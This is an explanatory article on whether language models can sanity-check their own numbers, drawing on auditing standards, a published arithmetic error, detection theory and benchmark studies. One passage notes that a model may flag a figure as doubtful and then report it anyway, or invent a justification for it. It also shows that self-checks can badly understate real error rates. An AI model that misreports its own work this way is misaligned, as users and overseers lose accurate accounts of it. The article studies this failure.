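# Training language models to sanity-check their own numbers

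## What a sanity check on a number is

A sanity check on a number is a quick test of whether the number could be right, without redoing the full calculation. Physicists, engineers and accountants use such tests, and auditors have written rules for them. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce numbers in spreadsheets, simulations and financial reports. Researchers have begun to ask whether a model can learn to run sanity checks on its own numbers, and how far those checks can replace checks by someone else.

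An error from 2024 shows how little work a sanity check can take. That October, the journal *Chemosphere* published a study of flame retardants in black plastic household goods, including kitchen utensils and toys. For one of the retardants, BDE-209, the US Environmental Protection Agency has a reference dose, in effect a daily limit, of 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. The researchers multiplied this by 60 to get the limit for a 60-kilogram adult, but wrote 42,000 nanograms a day instead of 420,000. They had estimated that utensils expose a person to 34,700 nanograms a day, so the exposure looked like 83% of the limit when it was about 8%. A newspaper report quoted by FlowingData (2024) credits Joe Schwarcz, a chemist at McGill University, with finding the error. The researchers later published a correction, according to National Geographic's *Here's why everybody is currently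 avoiding black plastic kitchen utensils*. They stood by their conclusions and still warned people off the products, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Your black plastic kitchen utensils aren’t so toxic after all* (2024).

Peer review missed this error, which could be found in a few seconds without measuring any plastic again. Ten times 7,000 is already 70,000, so sixty times 7,000 cannot be 42,000. Dividing 42,000 by 7,000 also reveals the error, because the result would mean the adult weighed six kilograms, about as much as a baby.

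### The auditor's version

Auditors call their form of sanity check an analytical procedure. In the United States, the rules for it are in *AS 2305*, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of public companies. The premise is that plausible relationships among data will continue to hold unless something known has changed them. An auditor can therefore predict what a figure should be and investigate further if the actual figure is far from the prediction.

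The auditor begins by choosing a relationship that is plausible and predictable. Interest expense is a good example because a contract sets it as the interest rate times the outstanding debt. The Center for Audit Quality (2024), which represents US public company auditors, used this example in a letter to the regulator and added that the auditor should read the debt agreement to confirm that the relationship holds. Last year's maintenance and advertising costs are a poor guide to this year's because managers decide how much to spend and when. Some data only appear to be related, so the auditor has to understand the reason for a relationship before relying on it.

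The auditor uses the relationship to form an expectation, which is the value or range to compare with the recorded amount. If a company owed $200 million all year at 5%, the expectation is $10 million of interest. The smaller the error the auditor wants to catch, the more precise the expectation must be, and more detailed data helps. For example, if a company overstates its March sales by $4 million and understates its October sales by the same amount, the errors cancel out in the annual total but appear in a monthly comparison. When the PCAOB (2024) proposed to rewrite the standard, it reported that its staff had seen auditors use expectations too imprecise to reveal a difference that might have been a material misstatement, meaning an error large enough to matter to investors.

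The auditor next sets a threshold, the largest difference they will accept without further investigation. Say it is $1.5 million. The auditor should choose it with materiality in mind and allow for several small errors adding up to a large one. A lower threshold catches more errors but also makes the auditor investigate more figures that are correct. Professionals disagree about where to set it. The 2024 proposal would have capped it at "tolerable misstatement", the amount of error the auditor has decided to accept in an account. The Center for Audit Quality objected that a higher threshold can be reasonable when the auditor is also testing the account in other ways.

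The auditor then compares the expected interest with the amount the company recorded. If the company recorded $7.5 million, the gap is $2.5 million, which is over the threshold, so the auditor has to investigate. The expectation may have been wrong. For example, the managers might explain that the company repaid $100 million halfway through the year, which would lower the expected interest to exactly $7.5 million. Under AS 2305, the auditor should ordinarily support such an explanation with other evidence, so the auditor checks the bank records. If they show the repayment, the gap is explained. If they don't, the auditor needs further tests to determine whether the company understated its interest.

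The comparison helps the auditor decide where to focus effort, but it doesn't establish the right number. AS 2305 therefore treats analytical procedures as unlikely to be enough by themselves where the risk of a material error is significant. It also treats them as poorly suited to finding fraud, since managers who override the company's controls can adjust the relationships the auditor relies on.

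### Why the expectation must come from somewhere else

All of this depends on the expectation being independent of the number being tested. If the auditor doesn't have the debt agreement, and calculates the interest rate by dividing the recorded interest, R, by the debt, D, then the expected interest is (R/D) × D = R. The gap between expected and recorded interest is therefore zero, whatever the company recorded.

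Partial dependence also weakens a check, and is harder to spot. An auditor who independently estimates $10 million and then sees $7.5 million in the books might split the difference and expect $8.75 million. This shrinks the gap from $2.5 million to $1.25 million, which is under the threshold.

The regulator calls this circular auditing, and its 2024 proposal would have banned auditors from basing an expectation on the company's amount or anything derived from it. Under the existing, softer standard, auditors should consider, among other things, whether the data behind the expectation came from independent sources. The Center for Audit Quality supported the aim of the ban but worried that auditors would read it as forbidding all use of company data. It argued that an auditor can properly predict interest from a debt balance that the lender has confirmed, or predict this year's payroll from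 last year's audited cost per employee and this year's headcount. These predictions use company figures other than the one being tested.

The ban did not become a rule. An earlier agenda, the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, and Rulemaking Projects*, gave 2025 as the expected year of adoption. New leaders then took over the board, and in May 2026 they dropped almost all pending projects, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026). Ho (2026), in *PCAOB to Seek Public Input on Standard-Setting Agenda for First Time*, counted three items on the new agenda, none about analytical procedures. By November the board had added projects on fraud, auditor independence and other subjects, but the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* still had no entry for analytical procedures. AS 2305 remains in force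 and has changed little since it was written in 1989.

The logic applies to language models with some force. A model generates each word from the text that precedes it, so if it writes an answer before estimating what the answer should be, the estimate is based partly on that answer. As a remedy, the physicist Engelhardt (2026) proposes in *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* that students who direct AI agents to write simulations predict the sign, units and rough size of the result before anything runs, and without using the tool.

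Hiding a model's first answer from it does not make its second attempt fully independent. If the model misread "thousands of dollars" as "dollars" in a table heading, it may well do so again, and the two results will agree. Comparing the number with the expectation does not reveal this kind of mistake, called a shared error, because both contain it. Engelhardt ranks asking the same model again as the weakest way to get an independent answer, because both runs share the model's systematic biases, and solving the problem by a genuinely different method as the strongest.

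### Checks a model could run on its own output

Engelhardt also gives students a list of checks, most of which take minutes. Several apply directly to a model's own numbers, as do a few from accounting. The examples below are invented.

| Check | What it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Order of magnitude | Is the number within a factor of ten or so of a rough estimate? | A city of 1 million people cannot plausibly use 150 million cubic metres of tap water a day. That is 150,000 litres each, about a thousand times too much. |
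| Ratio test | Does one quantity divided by a related one fall in a plausible range? | A payroll of $90 million for 300 staff is $300,000 each. Last year it was $75,000. |
| Identity check | Does a relation that must hold exactly in fact hold? | Assets are $500 million, but liabilities of $320 million plus equity of $150 million make $470 million. |
| Units | Do the units combine into the unit of the answer? | 90 km per hour for 20 minutes is 30 km. Multiplying 90 by 20 gives 1,800, which is not in kilometres. |
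| Bounds | Is the number inside the range that logic allows? | The mean of test scores that run from 12 to 40 cannot be 46. |
| Limiting case | Does the method give the known answer when an input goes to an extreme? | At 0% interest, a $12,000 loan over 12 months costs $1,000 a month. A formula that returns $1,060 is wrong. |
| Prior knowledge | Does the number fit what the checker already knows? | A table puts the population of France at 6.8 million. It is about 68 million. |

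These checks differ in how much a failure proves. A broken identity, an impossible mean or a mismatch of units means something is definitely wrong, though not necessarily the number being checked. A strange ratio is only grounds for suspicion. The company with the $300,000 salaries, for example, may now employ surgeons instead of clerks.

The checks also miss different errors. An order-of-magnitude test would pass a payroll figure that is 20% too high. An identity check would catch a one-dollar discrepancy on a balance sheet but pass a company that had overstated both its assets and its equity by $30 million, because the two sides would still agree. A unit check would have missed the error in the black plastic calculation, because nanograms per kilogram times kilograms does give nanograms. Prior knowledge would have helped few readers, since hardly anyone knows a figure for BDE-209. Catching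 the error took a rough multiplication or a ratio.

Press coverage of the same study contains a number that passes most of the checks on the list. The Los Angeles Times reported that the researchers had found toxic chemicals in 85% of 203 items. National Geographic reported 17 out of 20 tested items, which is also 85%. The percentages agree, but the number of items differs by a factor of about ten. "85% of 203" doesn't look odd on its own, so a reader needs the other article or the paper to see a reason to question it.

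Engelhardt acknowledges that the listed checks catch some errors but not all, and that when an AI agent runs them on its own simulation, each check is only as trustworthy as the agent. A self-check is done by the same model that produced the number, with no new information from outside. An outside check comes from another model, a program, a data source or a person.

### Expecting, noticing and acting

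A successful self-check needs three abilities, and a model may have one without the others.

To sanity-check a number, a language model has to be able to form an expectation of what the number should be. Researchers can test this by asking the model to estimate a quantity without showing it any candidate answer, then measuring how far off the estimate is. Orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, are the natural scale for this error, so an estimate that is two orders of magnitude off is wrong by a factor of 100.

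It has to notice when a number conflicts with that expectation. The utensils study gave 7,000 times 60 as 42,000. Its researchers could certainly do the multiplication, but they evidently did not compare the result with a rough guess. A model might likewise answer "420,000" when asked for the product, yet miss the same error in the middle of a long report. To test for noticing, experimenters plant errors in material such as financial statements and count what the model flags. The catch rate is the share of wrong numbers it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct numbers it flags. The catch rate means little without the false alarm rate, since a model that flagged everything would catch every error.

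Finally, the model has to act on the conflict by recalculating, looking for more evidence, or at least telling the user that the figure is doubtful. A model can write that a result seems too low and then report it anyway, or invent a reason why the low figure makes sense. In an audit, managers would give that explanation and someone else would have to corroborate it, but in a self-check the same model gives the explanation and decides whether to accept it. To tell whether a model has this ability, you need a record of the whole task, from first calculation to final report.

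Each of the three therefore needs its own evidence. A high score on estimation questions shows that a model could have caught an error, but not that it would have.

### Training against answers that a program can check

Much of the work on improving these abilities uses reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and picks one. The model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers, determine those probabilities. Training on a huge body of text sets the weights first, and reinforcement learning then adjusts them according to how well the model's own attempts at a task turn out.

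The simplest kind of task has an answer that a program can check. The trainers have the model attempt a maths problem several times, and they already know the answer. The attempts differ because the model picks its words partly at random. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The training software then changes the model's weights to make the words in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable. It repeats this over many problems.

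In one common version, the size of the push depends on how an attempt's reward compares with the average for the same problem. If two attempts out of eight are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right attempt counts for 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and each wrong one for 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every attempt counts for 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem.

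Training that rewards a model only for its final answer can teach it to check its work without anyone showing it how. If an attempt includes a rough estimate, a remark that the first answer is ten times too small, and a corrected answer that matches the key, the reward makes all of that text more probable, including the check. But a correct answer reached without a check gets the same reward, and an attempt that ends with a correct statement that its own result must be wrong gets none, just like a confident mistake. This training therefore favours sanity checks only so far as they lead to more right answers, and it gives the model no reason to report a doubt it cannot resolve.

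Verification training rewards a model for correctly judging whether a proposed answer to a problem is right. The trainers still need to know the true answer to score the judgement. A user who asks a model for next year's payroll doesn't have the true answer, so the training helps there only if the habit of checking carries over to numbers that nobody has checked.

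## What theory says a check can catch

A sanity check compares a number with an estimate of what it should be, so it will sometimes flag a correct number and sometimes pass a wrong one. How often each error happens depends on how good the estimate is and where the checker sets the threshold.

### A check as a noisy detector

Suppose a model produces a number and then forms a separate expectation of it. Errors here are in orders of magnitude (base-10 logarithms), so a factor of 10 counts as 1 and a factor of 2 as about 0.3. Assume the expectation's error follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, so about two thirds of expectations fall within a factor of three of the truth. With a threshold of one order of magnitude, the check flags any number more than ten times larger or smaller than the expectation.

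If the number is correct, the gap between it and the expectation is just the expectation's own error. That error has to exceed two standard deviations to trigger a flag, which happens about 4.6% of the time. If the number is ten times too large, the typical gap is one order of magnitude, exactly at the threshold, and the check catches half of such errors. In general, for a number that is off by d orders of magnitude, with threshold t and standard deviation σ,

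P(flag) = Φ((d − t)/σ) + Φ((−d − t)/σ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The table applies the formula to this estimator and to one with twice the standard deviation.

| The number is | Share flagged, σ = 0.5 | Share flagged, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| correct | 4.6% | 32% |
| off by a factor of 2 | 9% | 34% |
| off by a factor of 10 | 50% | 52% |
| off by a factor of 100 | 98% | 84% |
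| off by a factor of 1,000 | almost 100% | 98% |

Even the better estimator is nearly blind to a factor of 2.

The value of a flag also depends on how common errors are. If 50 of 1,000 numbers are off by a factor of 10 and the rest are right, the better estimator flags 25 of the wrong ones and 43 of the right ones, so about 37% of its flags are correct. Of the 932 numbers that pass, 25 are wrong, so the error rate drops from 5% to 2.7%. That could be worthwhile if following up a flag takes little work.

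The worse estimator catches 26 of the 50 errors but also flags 301 correct numbers. Only 8% of its flags are real errors, so anyone following them up would soon stop. Raising the threshold to two orders of magnitude brings the false alarm rate back to 4.6% but cuts the catch rate to 16%. A better expectation avoids this trade-off. With a standard deviation of 0.25 and a threshold of 0.5, the check catches 98% of factor-of-10 errors at the same 4.6% false alarm rate.

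*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) measures the value of passing a check by the pass rate for correct answers divided by the pass rate for wrong ones. A pass multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. For the better estimator, the ratio is 0.954/0.5, or about 1.9, which raises the odds from 19:1 to 36:1. For the worse one, it is about 1.4.

Real checkers have done worse than the 50% pass rate for wrong answers. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, gave school maths problems to models of several sizes and had another model, GPT-4o mini, judge the solutions without the answer key. It passed 12% of the smallest model's wrong answers but 55% of those from a model 28 times larger. They attribute the rise to the stronger model making subtler errors. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*,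 likewise found that the strength of the model that made an error affects how easy the error is to detect. Stronger checkers in Rajput and colleagues' study passed only 5% to 9% of wrong answers to harder problems, but one of them flagged 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong.

### When the expectation shares the mistake

So far, the expectation's error has been unrelated to any mistake in the number. Now suppose the model took a price from a table with a misplaced decimal point and used it for both the number and the expectation, making both ten times too large. These two errors cancel in the comparison, leaving only the expectation's ordinary error, as if the number were correct. The catch rate therefore falls from 50% to 4.6%, the same as the false alarm rate.

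The check now flags about two of the 50 wrong numbers, along with the same 43 correct ones. Aksu's ratio is exactly 1, and about 5% of the flagged numbers are wrong, no better than picking numbers at random.

A more precise estimator is less likely to catch a shared mistake, because only random error can expose one. A perfectly consistent model would never catch one. If only half of the errors are shared, the catch rate is the average of 50% for unshared errors and 4.6% for shared ones, or about 27%.

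Looking at the number first weakens the check in a different way. Suppose the checker moves its expectation halfway towards the number, measured in orders of magnitude, like the auditor who split the difference. This halves every gap between the expectation and the number, which has the same effect as doubling the threshold for raising an alarm. The check then catches 2.3% of factor-of-10 errors and almost never raises a false alarm, so it would look good to anyone who counted only its alarms.

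The check's own results cannot show how many errors it misses. Rajput and colleagues saw this when they repeatedly retrained a small model on corrections to the answers that its checker had rejected. The checker's estimate of the error rate in answers delivered to users stayed near 3%, while the actual rate, which they could measure only because they had kept the answer key, ranged from 14% to 32%.

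### Adding more checks

If one check multiplies the odds by 1.9, five independent checks of the same quality multiply them by about 25. That would cut the error rate in the example from 5% to 0.2%. But five checks by the same model are unlikely to be independent. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out what happens when the checks are only partly independent.

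In Han's model, an answer goes through k checks and reaches the user only if it passes all of them. Each wrong answer has its own probability, α, of passing a single check. For a blatant error α is close to 0, and for a mistake that the checker shares it is close to 1. Han assumes that, for a given wrong answer, the k verdicts are independent draws with the same α. The simplest version also assumes that correct answers always pass. If p₀ is the share of answers that are correct to begin with, then the share correct among those that pass k checks is

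r_k = p₀ / (p₀ + (1 − p₀) m_k),

where m_k is the average of α^k over the wrong answers, in other words the fraction of wrong answers that survive all k checks.

Two extreme cases show why the average alone is not enough. Let half of the answers be correct, and let a single check pass 30% of the wrong ones. If every wrong answer has a 30% chance of passing, then 9% survive two checks and 0.24% survive five. But if 30% of wrong answers always pass and the other 70% never do, 30% survive one check and 30% survive a hundred. The two checkers look identical after one round. Han calculates a case in between, where the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer is 0.3:

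| Number of checks | Correct answers among those that pass, if checks are independent | With a correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

After ten checks, the true failure rate is about 3,000 times the rate expected if the checks were independent. The first check removes the easy errors, so each later check is left with errors that the earlier ones missed.

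Reliability also has a ceiling if some errors always pass. If those errors are a share s of all wrong answers, m_k cannot fall below s, and reliability cannot rise above p₀ / (p₀ + (1 − p₀)s). With half of the answers correct and s at 10%, the limit is 91%. In the earlier example, 95% of numbers were correct. If a fifth of the errors were shared misreadings that always passed, about 1% of the accepted numbers would still be wrong after any number of checks.

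Adding more checks can even lower the share of accepted answers that are correct, if correct answers can fail too. In one of Han's examples, a check passes 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones on average. The share of accepted answers that are correct rises from 50% to 79% after five checks, then falls to 62% after twenty. It falls because fewer correct answers than wrong ones pass nearly every time, so a long series of checks eventually rejects the remaining correct answers faster than the remaining wrong ones.

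These results come from a theoretical model of checking, and Han has tested the methods for estimating its parameters only on synthetic data. The model treats all checks as interchangeable, which suits repeated calls to one language model better than a mix of a language model, a calculator and a database. Two verdicts on each of a few thousand wrong answers are enough to measure the correlation. The ceiling is much harder to measure. With five verdicts per answer, simulated data with a 91% ceiling looked almost the same as data with no ceiling. Both measurements need wrong answers that the language model itself produced, because a checker may be good at spotting errors that the language model would never make.

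Brilliant (2026), in *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs*, reaches a related conclusion using information theory. Let Z be the blind spots shared by a model's answers and its self-checks. If the self-check's verdict depends on correctness only through Z, then no amount of self-critique can provide more information about correctness than Z contains. Brilliant treats this condition as an assumption. The bound could be generous in practice, and it doesn't apply to a proof checker or an executed test, which gets information about correctness without relying on Z.

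A limit also appears when the model rewrites its answer instead of accepting or rejecting it. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues derive a formula in which accuracy approaches an upper limit, and the gap shrinks by a constant factor each round. For example, if a model keeps 95% of its right answers and corrects 10% of its wrong ones in every round, its accuracy settles at 67%, where corrections and new mistakes balance.

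The obvious remedy is to use checks that fail for different reasons. Switching to another company's model may only partly achieve this. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash about past closing values of the S&P 500 share index. Both were over 90% accurate, but their errors fell on the same questions more than twice as often as chance would predict, perhaps because some dates are hard for any model.

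### Is checking easier than solving?

Shared error would matter less if checking a number used a different and easier method than producing it, as it clearly does for some problems. Recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, but anyone can confirm a proposed pair in a split second, as *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) points out. According to *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a reliable checker would always let you solve a problem by trying candidates until one passed, so solving differs from checking in how much computation the search takes. Whether fast checking always implies a fast way to solve is the P versus NP question, and most researchers believe it does not.

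For everyday numbers, the nearest equivalent is substituting the answer back into the equation. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer is 10 cents for the ball, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20, which is too much. This check takes two additions and no algebra. *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* (Wu and Yao, 2025) uses the puzzle to explain how checking even an arbitrary guess might help a model, by forcing it to write out a condition it had skipped.

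The benefit depends on writing that condition out correctly. A model that reads "costs $1 more than the ball" as "costs $1" will find that 10 cents passes, because $1.00 plus $0.10 is $1.10. Identity checks are similar. Adding liabilities to equity doesn't require knowing how the accountants valued the assets, so most valuation errors cannot carry over into the addition, but a misread column heading still could.

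*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) shows that a model can check solutions to a problem it cannot solve. Researchers trained a small language model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. The model judged new examples almost perfectly but could not produce a valid route. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports that, in harder mathematics, models were also more accurate at judging the steps of their own solutions than at writing them.

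A check that is easy for a computer program may still be hard for a language model, though. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* uses the common example of Sudoku, which is slow to solve and trivial to check. In *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), models attempted small Sudokus repeatedly and then kept the solutions they rated best. Only the largest models improved, one of them from 9% correct to 26%.

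The argument that checking is easier than answering is weakest when both need the same knowledge. If a question has only one right answer, a model that can solve it can always check an answer by working out its own and comparing, as *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) notes. But for many questions a model may have no other way to check, and then checking takes as much work as answering and can repeat the same mistakes. On two sets of exam questions, the models' accuracy at checking was close to their accuracy at solving, and the smaller models were worse at checking. The scoring was strict, since a model had to accept the right option and reject every wrong one.

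When a model recalls a fact, it has even fewer ways to reach the answer by a second method. When Song and colleagues had models filter their own answers to trivia questions, accuracy rose by less than one percentage point, even for a model that got 41% right unaided. A model that misremembers a city's population will probably accept the same wrong figure when it checks.

Davidson and colleagues have newer evidence that recognising a fact can be easier than recalling it. They taught models invented facts, and the models learned to confirm the facts before they learned to state them. They then asked GPT 5.4 about basketball games from around 2013. It gave the right score half the time, but when shown a score, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of altered ones. By Aksu's ratio, passing such a check multiplies the odds that a score is correct by almost seven.

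The two results are less contradictory than they seem. Davidson and colleagues altered the scores at random, by one to ten points, whereas the trivia models were judging their own answers. A model's own errors are likely to seem plausible to it, so the ratio of seven probably overstates how well a model can check itself. Recognition also lagged when facts changed. After further training replaced an invented fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer when asked but still confirmed the old one. Such a model could give a company's current headcount and still accept a payroll calculation that used last year's.

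## How well models estimate quantities

The two estimators in the calculations above were usually within a factor of three or ten of the truth. Real models have done both better and worse, depending partly on how widely the answer could vary.

### Fermi problems

A Fermi problem asks for a quantity that is hard to look up or measure, such as the number of pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who could make good estimates from very little data. The usual method is to split the quantity into parts that are easier to guess. Pennsylvania covers about 119,000 square kilometres and a penny about 2.85 square centimetres, so it would take roughly 400 trillion pennies to cover the state.

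Kalyan and colleagues published a collection of such questions, realFP, in 2021. It has 185 questions for training, 185 for validation and 558 for testing. If A is the true answer and A′ the model's, the score is

max(0, 1 − |log₁₀(A′/A)| / 3).

If the true value is 300 million and the model answers 6 million, the answer is 50 times too low. The base-10 logarithm of 50 is 1.70, so the score is 1 − 1.70/3, or 0.43. An answer ten times too high or too low scores 0.67, and one off by a factor of 1,000 or more scores 0.

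*LLM for Complex Reasoning Task* (Liu, Rabat Villarreal and colleagues, 2025) gave the test questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3, all now old models. Average scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.50, depending on the model and the prompt. A score of 0.5 means the average miss was 1.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 30, even with misses capped at three orders.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, ran a far larger experiment on 529 of the same questions. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models had 3 to 72 billion parameters (adjustable weights). The researchers switched off the models' thinking modes, in which a model reasons at length before it answers. Most of the models answered each question about 350 times.

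An answer counted as right to the order of magnitude if it was within half an order of the true value, a factor of about three. The 15 models met this standard on 12% to 34% of questions and were off by more than a factor of 100 on 30% to 63%. The table shows results for six of the models.

| Model | Median error (orders of magnitude) | Within a factor of about 3 | Within a factor of 10 | Off by more than a factor of 100 |
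|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.95 | 34% | 53% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.07 | 28% | 48% | 34% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1.17 | 27% | 45% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.39 | 24% | 40% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.92 | 19% | 33% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.88 | 12% | 22% | 63% |

The best of them, gpt-oss-20b, beat models more than three times its size. It would still make a poor checker, because with a threshold of one order of magnitude it would flag almost half of all correct numbers.

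The answers to these questions are harder to estimate than most numbers in a spreadsheet. They range from 10⁻²⁹ to 10⁹⁰, although half lie between about 60 and 40 million. The answer key contains some mistakes. Fortuna and Bertalanič found 29 questions on which the models agreed with each other but not with the key. Removing these questions lowered the median error only slightly, from 1.86 to 1.78 orders of magnitude.

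All 15 models also overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, typically switching from one to the other at about two million. An error that moves a number towards that point can therefore make it look more plausible than the correct figure. For example, the trend line for Qwen3-14B puts its estimate of a quantity of 10 billion at about 440 million. If a report gives the quantity as 1 billion, ten times too low, the reported figure is only 2.3 times the model's estimate, so a check with a threshold of one order of magnitude would pass it. The same check would flag the correct figure, which is 23 times the estimate.

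### Errors that averaging cannot remove

An obvious way to get a better estimate is to ask the model thirty times and average the answers. This works if the errors are random. To see how far they were, Fortuna and Bertalanič split the error of each answer, in orders of magnitude, into three parts:

error = μ + c + u.

Here μ is the model's average error over all questions, c is the additional error common to all its answers to one question, and u is the remainder, which varies from answer to answer. For example, if the truth is 1,000 and a model answers 20,000, 25,000 and 30,000, all three answers are about 25 times too high. They share an error of about 1.4 orders of magnitude and differ from one another by less than 0.2 orders.

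Let A be the variance of c across questions and B the average variance of u. The average of N answers, taken on the logarithmic scale, then has an expected squared error of

μ² + A + B/N.

Only the last term, B/N, shrinks as N grows. In the median model, A made up 91% of A + B. If μ is zero and A + B is 1, thirty answers reduce the squared error only from 1 to 0.906 + 0.094/30, or 0.909, which is about the reduction that 1.1 independent answers would give.

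In the experiment, averaging thirty answers reduced the absolute error by a median of 1.7%, and by 5.4% at most. If the errors had been purely random, averaging would have reduced it by 74% to 79%. A second estimate made the same way will therefore usually have most of the same error as the first.

The pull towards the middle explains only about a sixth of the common part of the error. The rest is specific to each question, and different models share much of it. With the pull removed, the errors of two different models on the same questions still correlated at between 0.60 and 0.69. The models may have learned the same wrong facts from similar text, or the questions may be misleading, but the data cannot separate these causes.

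Discussion between copies of a model made their answers more alike but barely more accurate. After five copies had seen each other's answers and revised their own twice, the spread of their answers had fallen by 93%, while the variance of the error they shared had fallen by 1%. Teams of different models did a little better. A mixed team of five similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error than teams made up of copies of just one of them, but none of 4,928 mixtures significantly beat a team made up only of copies of the most accurate model.

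The researchers had models list the factors of an estimate and let a calculator multiply them, which should have prevented arithmetic mistakes. Instead, the average error rose by 0.54 orders of magnitude, and the share of answers off by more than a factor of 100 rose from 52% to 67%. Adding a list of reference values, such as the world's population and the density of water, made the estimates even worse. The models were evidently choosing the wrong factors, and multiplying several wrong factors can produce a larger error than making a single guess.

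### Narrower questions and stronger models

Fortuna and Bertalanič did not test frontier models, and their limit on answer length ruled out extended reasoning. Other researchers have tested stronger models on narrower quantities and found much smaller errors.

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models 400 questions about groups of people, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. They calculated the correct answers from raw data so that a model could not recall a published figure. Claude Opus 4.5 missed by a median of 23%. Gemini 3 Pro missed by 16% to 21%, although it gave no usable answer to a fifth of the questions at its lowest reasoning setting. GPT-5.2 missed by 71% with little reasoning and 37% with a lot, but more reasoning did not consistently help across all the models.

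A miss of 23% is only about a tenth of an order of magnitude, but many of the answers were percentages, which leave less room for error than a count of pennies. If the true value is 40%, someone who answers 50% to everything is off by only a quarter. The models beat a constant guess of 50% on 89% of the personality questions but on only 61% of those from a US health survey, where their median estimate was 18% and the median true value was 40%.

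In a small trial, web search more than doubled Claude Sonnet 4.5's median error and raised Gemini 3 Pro's by 77%, perhaps because no web page contained the exact statistic. GPT-5.2 seemed to improve, but the sample was too small to be sure.

More recent models have shown similar accuracy on the populations of neighbourhoods. Shah, Joshi and Joshi (2026), in *Same Place, Different Answer*, asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 to estimate the populations of census tracts, areas that typically hold a few thousand people, in the county that contains Chicago. The prompt gave each tract's location and land area. The median errors were 15% and 17%, compared with 62% from multiplying the land area by the county's average density. However, a simple statistical formula based on the land areas and populations of other places in the county also had a median error of 15%.

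*OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) measures how many data points a model's expectation is worth. Its benchmark has 178 statistics on pay, company funding and health. Many concern narrow groups, such as the average weight of US adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The model gives a prior, which is its probability distribution for the answer before it sees any data. The benchmark compares this with a calculation that assumes almost nothing at first and then updates on five records drawn at random from the group in question.

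| Subject | o4-mini closer than 5 records | o4-mini closer than 30 records | o4-mini plus 5 records closer than 5 records alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 37% | 9% | 71% |
| Company funding | 51% | 51% | 70% |
| Health | 74% | 38% | 70% |

On average across the subjects, the expectation that OpenAI's o4-mini gave was about as useful as five records. That isn't much, but when Renda and colleagues combined it with real data, it improved the estimate about 70% of the time. They left the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, out of the main comparison because it handled units so badly. Its average error was orders of magnitude larger than the other models'.

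A model's expectation can also make an estimate worse. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) audited the use of such expectations, called priors, in regression, which estimates how much each of several features contributes to an outcome. For house prices, the model might estimate how much an extra bathroom adds and give a confidence level. A statistical program then adjusts these estimates to fit a small sample of real sales.

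With data from 20 New York sales, guesses from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite cut the prediction error by 5.8% compared with the best method that used no model guesses. The sales were from May and June 2026, after the model's training had ended. With 100 sales, the advantage was gone. Guesses from Claude Opus 4.7 or from both models helped slightly on two of three older datasets. On the third, they raised the average error, mostly because of a few extreme cases. In a wider test on 18 problems, Gemini's guesses clearly helped on six, by up to 7.4%, and clearly hurt on four, by up to 57%.

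The errors had much the same structure as those on Fermi problems. They correlated at 0.9 or higher across most repeated answers, rephrased questions and even the two companies' models, and the average of 20 answers was no more accurate than a single answer. Zou and Liu traced much of this error to models confusing two effects. Houses with more bedrooms sell for more, largely because they are bigger, so an extra bedroom may add little to the price once floor area is held constant. The correct answer for the regression is the effect with floor area held constant, but the models tended to give the overall price difference.

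Another test gave Gemini three invented problems based on known formulas in physics and economics, without showing it the formulas. Gemini got the direction of every real effect right and assigned zero effect to every irrelevant feature, but its estimates of the effects' sizes were inaccurate. A model may therefore be better at checking the sign of a relationship than its size.

### Ranges that are too narrow

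A model could set its own threshold by giving a range that it is 95% sure contains the truth, then flagging any number outside that range. If such ranges did contain the truth 95% of the time, the model would wrongly flag only 5% of correct numbers.

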